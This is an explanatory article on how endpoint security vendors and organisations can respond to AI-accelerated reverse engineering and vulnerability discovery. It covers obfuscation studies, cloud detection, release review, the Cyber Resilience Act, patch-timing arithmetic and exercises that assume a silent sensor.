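Elze calls the protection that a product gets from hidden logic "temporary friction". In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that protection remains by giving three AI agents 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions held in 2025. Each puzzle was a program that accepted only a secret input, and most used some protection against analysis. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19, Claude Code 15 and Codex 14. Between them, the agents solved 21 of the 24.

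Different protections caused different kinds of failure. Some programs hid their code until they ran, or stopped when they detected a debugger. The agents usually noticed these protections and got around them, but the extra work filled up their limited context. In one puzzle, none of the three agents found a workable way to debug the program, and all failed.

Other programs were deliberately complicated. Eight ran their code on an invented processor that existed only inside the program. Agents solved six of these, sometimes by writing their own tools for the invented instructions. But when code was hard to follow, they tended to choose a standard method, such as symbolic execution, and keep using it even after they stopped making progress.

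In one program, several agents analysed a decoy function that never ran and gave a wrong answer. They trusted the decompiler's output and explained away evidence that didn't fit. People had an advantage in a puzzle built on a modified open-source program because they could look up the original source code to see what had changed, while the agents assumed that the program followed the standard.

Nishizaka and colleagues conclude that a few protections that reliably break an agent's cycle of observing and planning should work better than many small obstacles. They are less hopeful about blocking decompilers. Without a decompiler, Codex still solved 14 puzzles and Claude Code solved 17, two more than with one. In DeepBinary, however, removing the decompiler cut the number of bugs GPT-6 Sol found by two thirds. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Windows components were far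 larger than the puzzles, most of which were small. Blocking decompilation might still slow the search for bugs in a whole sensor.

The puzzle results don't transfer directly to vulnerability research, which Nishizaka and colleagues didn't test, because a puzzle is certain to have an answer and an agent can tell when it has found it. The study also used models from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Still, other researchers have found that protections continue to work to some extent. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) reports that the best agents still fail on complex tasks involving obfuscation (deliberately making code hard to understand). In *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering, or at least trying to*, the security company Quarkslab says a customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either"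 to decide that obfuscation was obsolete after a model recovered hidden text from one of its protected libraries.

Obfuscation gives vendors an advantage because it hinders outsiders, who have only the binary, but not the vendor's own agents, which can read the source. It might also hide fixes. Altamura (2026), in *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering*, suggests diversification, which generally means giving each build of a program a different form. An attacker comparing two versions would then see many changes unrelated to the vulnerability.

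Obfuscated code can run more slowly and is harder to debug after a crash. Obfuscation also obstructs independent researchers and doesn't remove the flaws. Elze is right that a vendor shouldn't depend on secrecy, but delaying attackers by a few weeks can be worthwhile if the vendor uses the time to find and fix flaws.

### Deciding in the cloud

A vendor can protect its detection rules better by keeping them on its own servers. Attackers can still test how the product responds, but they have no local copy to study. The vendor can also analyse risky files on those servers, so that a parser flaw doesn't immediately give an attacker SYSTEM rights on the customer's computer. However, the vendor must then protect servers that handle files from many customers.

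The main drawback is that protection weakens when the connection fails. Elze lists a lost cloud connection among the states in which a sensor that raises no alerts may have missed something. An attacker might cut the connection deliberately. Customers may also object to sending files to a vendor, and a program can't always wait for the vendor's answer.

Most products will therefore need some local protection. In a press release about an industry award, CrowdStrike quotes analysts who say that Falcon has a main machine-learning model on the sensor and smaller ones that can work offline. Vendors could sensibly keep the rules that change often in the cloud and give the sensor enough to block common malware by itself. This doesn't help with the clean-up service, which has to run on the customer's machine.

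### Reviewing releases and fixes

AI review is now cheap enough to repeat before every release. GPT-6 Sol's first pass over DeepBinary's twelve Windows components cost about $4,300 in tokens, or about $360 per component. What a pass finds depends partly on chance, and different companies' models tend to find different flaws, so a vendor should run several passes with more than one model.

Giving a model the whole product at once is a mistake. In the conference talk *From Discovery to Patch*, Jiang says that models get worse as they receive more code, even when their context window still has room. Jiang's system therefore selects what each agent receives. To check a suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the system builds a proof of concept and runs it on a simulated machine until an error detector confirms the fault. Developers have confirmed 90 zero-days from the system, in software that includes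 the Linux kernel and VirtualBox. They have fixed 62 of these, and the other 28 still need fixes. Jiang gives no figure for false reports.

Every finding should come with a test that someone else can run. For a memory error, the test can be an input that crashes the program. For a logic error, it needs a rule about what must never happen, such as an ordinary user getting the product to delete a file that the user has no right to delete. Agents could then look for ways to break the rule, and the vendor could rerun successful attempts against every later version. Writing these rules takes people who know the product well, but the rules would help find the clean-up flaws that crash-based testing misses.

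After each fix, the vendor should look for the same mistake elsewhere and try to bypass the fix, as Trend Micro did with NVIDIA's patches. Microsoft's trouble with RoguePlanet shows what can happen otherwise. If an exploit is already public, the vendor may not have time to do this first, but it can release a narrow fix quickly as long as it continues the search afterwards.

The same agent shouldn't both write a fix and approve it. Jiang's system uses separate agents for the two jobs, a sensible precaution given how many AI-written patches Zhang and colleagues found to be wrong. Microsoft also keeps people in the review. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* reports that the company's system, MDASH, passes only its most certain findings to engineers, and that Microsoft can reverse a faulty change without removing the rest of an update. Reversing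 a security fix would presumably reopen the flaw.

Vendors need enough staff to check the flaws that AI tools report and fix the real ones. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about one in six of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software. A vendor that can check 20 reports a week gains little from an agent that produces 200, and an urgent report from outside the company may be overlooked among them. Vendors that budget for scanning should also budget for triage and repair.

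Vendors can also help by delivering fixes faster. Microsoft used to send updates for Defender's EDR sensor with the monthly Windows updates. Since late May 2026 it has been moving them to a separate channel, starting with Windows 10, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026). A fix no longer has to wait for the next monthly release, and usually doesn't need a restart. But customers who install updates by hand will miss these fixes unless they also install the new package.

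### Letting outsiders look

Outsiders will still find flaws that a vendor's own scans miss, as they did in Palo Alto's Prisma Access Agent. Bug bounties give them a reason to report these privately. Microsoft learned of SLYP's flaws this way before they became public. AI also makes it easy to submit convincing but false reports, so a vendor should ask for a proof of concept or another clear demonstration before paying. Bounties can't make up for handling reports badly, as BlueHammer's finder accused Microsoft of doing.

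Licence terms, refusals to sell and the minimum purchase sizes that Elze mentions can also keep honest researchers away. A ban on reverse engineering has a similar effect, and it doesn't stop criminals, who will ignore it. Vendors could offer research licences and promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report privately. They would get more reports, but some researchers would publish before a fix was ready. Access alone isn't enough, since flaws in ClamAV's public code went unnoticed for a long time.

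Vendors disagree about whom to tell when a flaw becomes known. CrowdStrike put its technical alert about FalconFlank in a portal that only customers could read. Keeping details private makes sense while a fix is unfinished and attackers don't know about the flaw. Once an exploit is public, secrecy mainly keeps information from researchers, prospective customers and anyone trying to compare vendors' records. A vendor could publish the affected versions and the workaround immediately, and hold back technical details until most customers have the fix.

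AI companies have limited access to their strongest cyber models. Vetted access helped Trail of Bits and Anthropic report old flaws in ClamAV, but Tencent's system found one of them too, so limiting access to one model won't keep a flaw secret for long. Small vendors and independent researchers may lose more from the limits than well-funded attackers do. A large vendor with access could reduce this disadvantage by inviting outside researchers to use the model on its products.

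### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is making some of these changes a legal duty. It classes software that "searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" as an important product, which faces stricter checks than ordinary software. The act also covers cloud processing that the vendor is responsible for and the product needs to work, so vendors can't avoid the rules by moving decisions to their servers.

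The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. When a vendor learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has to send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The vendor must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

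A public exploit triggers these duties only if the vendor learns that someone has used it. The three Defender flaws that attackers exploited in April would have qualified if the rules had applied by then. The reports go to authorities and users rather than the general public, so a notice in a customer portal may well be enough at this stage.

Most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Vendors will have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways an attacker can reach those products, and test them regularly. They will also need a policy for handling outside reports and a list of the main components in each product. That list should make it harder to overlook libraries as outdated as Symantec's. Vendors must also deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible.

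Vendors will find it harder to justify fixing flaws without disclosing them. Once a security update is available, the vendor must publicly describe the flaw, its severity and the affected product. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update, but only in justified cases. The act requires vendors to assess their own risks and choose suitable measures, but it doesn't prescribe sandboxes, memory-safe languages or AI review.

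According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, makers of anti-malware software can assess their own compliance if they fully follow a recognised European standard or common specifications, or hold a European security certificate. Vendors that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Products placed on the market before December 2027 come under the design rules only if the vendor substantially modifies them after that date. Vendors change their sensors often, so whether the design rules apply to these older products will depend largely on which updates regulators count as substantial.

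## What organisations can do

Most organisations that run an endpoint security product can't inspect its code, and Elze doesn't think they should have to. He advises them to assume that attackers have studied it and know what it misses. Recent tests suggest that removing the product would make organisations less safe, even though it has SYSTEM rights and unknown flaws.

### Why removing the product is a mistake

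In August 2026, CISA published the results of simulated attacks on a government services organisation and a water utility. At the utility, three employees clicked malicious links, and the EDR product raised an alert each time. Staff isolated the three computers after about 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's testers lost their access and could continue only because the utility's IT staff deliberately ran the testers' program on a chosen machine.

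The other organisation also had EDR alerts, but thousands of false alarms buried them. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that staff looked at some alerts from the real intrusion, couldn't work out who owned the affected system, and marked the alerts as false positives.

In an earlier CISA test, described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the organisation had no EDR on some old machines, and the testers stayed on those for months unnoticed. Elsewhere on the network, the EDR detected only a few of the testers' programs, and nobody read the alert it raised about the first phishing attempt. CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on EDR.

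Most flaws in these products are useful only to an intruder who is already on the machine, and the product is often what reveals that intruder. Removing a third-party product from an ordinary Windows PC also usually leaves Defender running, and Nightmare Eclipse published more exploits for Defender than for any other product. Removing a product does make sense if nobody monitors or updates it.

### Controls that work without the sensor

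The table gives effectiveness and cost ratings for common defences from *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*, published by the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The highest effectiveness rating is "essential", followed by "excellent" and "very good". The ratings date from 2017, so the costs are only a rough guide.

| Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Upkeep |
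|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | essential | medium | high | medium |
| Limited administrator rights | essential | medium | high | medium |
| Different administrator password on each computer | excellent | low | medium | low |
| Protected credentials | excellent | medium | medium | low |
| Automated analysis of central logs | excellent | low | very high | very high |
| EDR | very good | low | medium | medium |

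Application control lets a computer run only approved programs. Most of Nightmare Eclipse's exploits were programs that an intruder had to run on the machine, so application control could have stopped many of them before they reached the flaw. It wouldn't stop a malicious file from exploiting the scanner's parser, because the scanner is an approved program. The main drawback is the work of approving software, and employees get annoyed when they have to wait for approval. Elze wants it run in enforcement mode because audit mode only records what it would have blocked. The organisation in CISA's earlier test had made a similar mistake by leaving its web application firewall in monitoring mode.

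An intruder who gains SYSTEM rights often looks next for passwords and login tokens that work on other machines. Windows can keep some of these in an isolated area that even SYSTEM can't read directly. Elze says this makes common methods of stealing them "noisy and partial", whatever the EDR product detects. Turning the feature on may stop some older applications from working, and it can't protect passwords that people leave in files. CISA's testers found readable passwords in all three organisations. Organisations can search for such files without buying a new product, though the search takes staff time.

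Limiting administrator rights helps confine an intruder to one machine. If every laptop has the same administrator password, an intruder who steals it from one can log in to the rest. Elze also says that accounts with control of the whole network should never be used to log in to ordinary workstations. Administrators will need several accounts, which is inconvenient. Even with these measures, the intruder still gets everything on the first machine and whatever its user can reach.

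According to Paganini, CISA recommends protecting the systems that manage endpoints as strictly as domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a Windows network. An organisation should protect its security product's management server just as strictly, given what an attacker could do with the Apex One flaw.

Even if the sensor on a laptop misses an intruder, the intruder's logins to other systems leave records there. Elze recommends alerts for changes to privileged groups and for a login token that appears on a different device from the one that received it. Network records can reveal a server contacting an unfamiliar address. In CISA's earlier test, defenders analysing network traffic found much of the testers' activity on Linux servers but missed their activity on Windows, where CISA says monitoring for unusual logins would have revealed more.

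This is the most expensive measure in the table because people have to tune and read the alerts. An organisation with little money could start with its most powerful accounts, including those used by software. In both August tests, CISA's testers used an application's broad permissions to read email across the organisation, and neither organisation had restricted where such accounts could log in from.

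Elze also suggests collecting the sensor's raw events centrally, so an organisation can write its own detection rules. This helps if the sensor records an action but doesn't flag it. But an exploit that stops the sensor also stops those events, so the organisation needs Windows' own logs as well. It should set an alert for any machine that is still on the network but has stopped sending sensor data.

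Decoys are files, accounts or passwords that nobody has a reason to use, so any use of them is suspicious. They can catch an intruder whose methods match no detection rule, but only if the intruder touches them. They should take little effort to set up, though someone has to keep them believable and stop backup software from setting them off. A decoy account has an advantage over a decoy file because the login server records its use, whereas the alert for a file may depend on the sensor. Elze gives no test results for decoys, and the Australian ratings don't cover them.

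Few organisations can do all of this at once. The Australian Signals Directorate advises starting with the users and computers at highest risk. Elze suggests checking which product raises each serious alert, because if most come from one product, the other layers are "decorative". More tools won't necessarily help. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly.

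### Updating the sensor

An organisation needs to know which version of its endpoint security software each machine has. When CrowdStrike disclosed two flaws in its Windows sensor in 2025, customers had to find the machines with affected versions and upgrade them. An inventory should also record the date of the last content update, because the version number may not show whether a machine has a fix. Techzine reports that Kaspersky's fix for HardBreacher arrived automatically or through a manual database refresh. Laptops that have been offline for weeks need particular attention.

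Organisations should first install updates on a small group of machines that covers their main Windows versions, settings and business programs, since faults can come from a combination of these. Microsoft's *Apps might stop working on Windows 11, version 24H2 devices* (2024) describes a case in which Word and Excel could freeze after a Windows upgrade if a particular Falcon setting was on. An organisation that tested only new Falcon sensor versions would have missed this fault.

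Organisations should then update the rest of their machines quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists security software among commonly targeted applications and allows two weeks for updates. In high-threat environments, it shortens this to 48 hours if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. British guidance from 2024, reported by The Stack, recommends updating by default and allows a week for applications.

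Even 48 hours may be too long once an exploit is public. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that, among exploited flaws with a public proof of concept, attackers had used 91% within 48 hours. That figure excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits, so it isn't a reason to rush every update. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the low-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that the agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines and that CISA encourages private companies to do the same.

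Sometimes there is no update to install, and the best a customer can do is turn off the vulnerable feature, as CrowdStrike advised after FalconFlank. In *CrowdStrike Falcon zero-day privilege escalation*, the University of Michigan told its IT staff that its central security team had confirmed the recommended setting was already in place. To turn off a feature quickly, an organisation has to know which features are on and who can change them. It also needs a working login to the vendor's support portal, in case the details appear only there, and a reminder to turn the feature back on after the fix.

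### When waiting stops paying

In an AFP interview published by Khaleej Times, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance described the choice as weighing a 1% risk that a patch breaks something against an attack that could cost $50 million. To work out how long to wait, an organisation needs two more numbers. For illustration, assume that a bad update on every machine would cause a $2 million outage, and that each day without the fix carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack that the fix would have prevented.

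- Expected cost of updating every machine at once: 1% × $2 million = $20,000
- Expected cost of each day's delay: 0.01% × $50 million = $5,000
- Break-even point: $20,000 ÷ $5,000 = 4 days

After four days, waiting has cost more than it could possibly save, even if the delay removes all risk of a bad update. The result depends heavily on the chance of attack:

| Chance of a successful attack per day | Expected cost per day | Break-even point |
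|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 | 40 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | about 10 hours |

The best time to stop waiting is usually well before the break-even point. Suppose the organisation updates 5% of its machines first, and a one-day trial on them catches 90% of bad updates. If damage is proportional to the number of machines affected, the trial lowers the expected cost of a bad update from $20,000 to $2,900. The first day is worthwhile because it saves $17,100 and adds about $5,000 of attack risk. A second day would add another $5,000 of risk and save at most $1,900 more.

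If an exploit is public and the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, even a one-day trial is too long. A two-hour trial would add about $4,200 in expected losses, and would pay for itself if it caught more than 22% of bad updates. It would probably catch an update that crashes machines immediately, like CrowdStrike's in July 2024. If turning off the vulnerable feature cut the chance of attack by 90%, a full day's trial would make sense again.

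A hospital might estimate that an outage would cost $20 million. A second day of testing could then save up to $19,000, which might be worth the $5,000 of risk at the original 1 in 10,000 chance of attack.

The chance of attack is the hardest number to estimate. For most sensor flaws, it includes the chance that an intruder first gets onto a machine, which application control and the other measures can reduce. An organisation can still use the calculation to work out how high the chance of attack would have to be to change its decision.

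Small organisations may not have the staff to trial vendors' updates. Daniel advises them to accept the updates as fast as they can. The Australian Signals Directorate (2011) says that the protection gained by patching a flaw that attackers are exploiting "far outweighs" the unlikely need to undo the patch.

### An exercise with a silent sensor

Elze recommends exercises in which attackers and defenders work together on the assumption that the EDR product reports nothing from the first compromised machine. The organisation can simulate this by hiding that machine's alerts and events from the defenders taking part, while a colleague outside the exercise keeps monitoring those alerts and events. The sensor itself should stay on, since a real intruder might take advantage if it were off.

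The testers then carry out a series of harmless actions that an intruder might take. CISA's earlier test included 13 such events, and several would work here:

- creating a new administrator account
- making a domain controller contact an outside address
- sending a large amount of mock data out of the network
- using a decoy account, which wasn't one of CISA's events

For each action, the organisation should record whether anything blocked it, whether an alert fired, and how long someone took to read the alert and respond. Blocking and alerting should be recorded separately, because an action can be blocked without anyone noticing it. When CISA's testers created local administrator accounts, an automatic rule removed the accounts' rights, but the defenders received no alert about the new accounts. When the testers added an account to the group that controls the whole network, nobody noticed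 because the alert for this was off. The organisation turned the alert on, and it worked when the testers tried again.

The exercise should also test the response. Many EDR products isolate a machine by sending a command to its sensor, which may not work if an attacker controls the sensor. Staff should practise disconnecting the machine at the network and disabling its user's accounts. They should also find out who is authorised to do this at night, or to a system that another department owns. CISA's August tests suggest that unclear authority can be as damaging as a missing alert.

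Afterwards, the testers and defenders can write new detection rules together and repeat the tests that failed. In a 2024 advisory about another exercise, CISA proposed rules based on an intruder's behaviour, which don't depend on recognising a particular tool. CISA's earlier test took about three months, but a small organisation could try four or five actions in an afternoon.

### Questions to ask before buying

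The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to ask vendors how they use AI to find and patch flaws. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (2026), in *Frontier AI*, recommends learning how suppliers handle vulnerabilities in general. For an endpoint security product, useful questions include:

- Do you use AI to search the sensor itself, including its clean-up functions, and how many confirmed flaws did you fix last year?
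- Do you publish a CVE for every vulnerability, including those you find yourselves or fix through a content update?
- How long did your last five security fixes take, from the first report until 95% of customers' machines had them?
- Which parts of the sensor run in the kernel or as SYSTEM, and which parsers run in a sandbox?
- Can we stage and reverse both sensor and content updates, and see which machines have a particular fix?
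- Which features can we turn off separately, and what protection remains?
- What does the sensor stop doing when it is offline or under maintenance, and does the console show this?
- Can we export raw events, and what does that cost?
- May we, or researchers we hire, test the product and publish the results after a fix?

Figures and documents are better evidence than a vendor's assurances. A vendor that reports many flaws may be searching harder than one that reports none, so a low CVE count isn't a good reason to choose a product. Vendors may refuse to answer some questions, especially from small customers, but a buyer has more influence before signing than afterwards. The buyer can also ask the vendor to put the most important answers in the contract, such as the time limits for fixes and the right to test.
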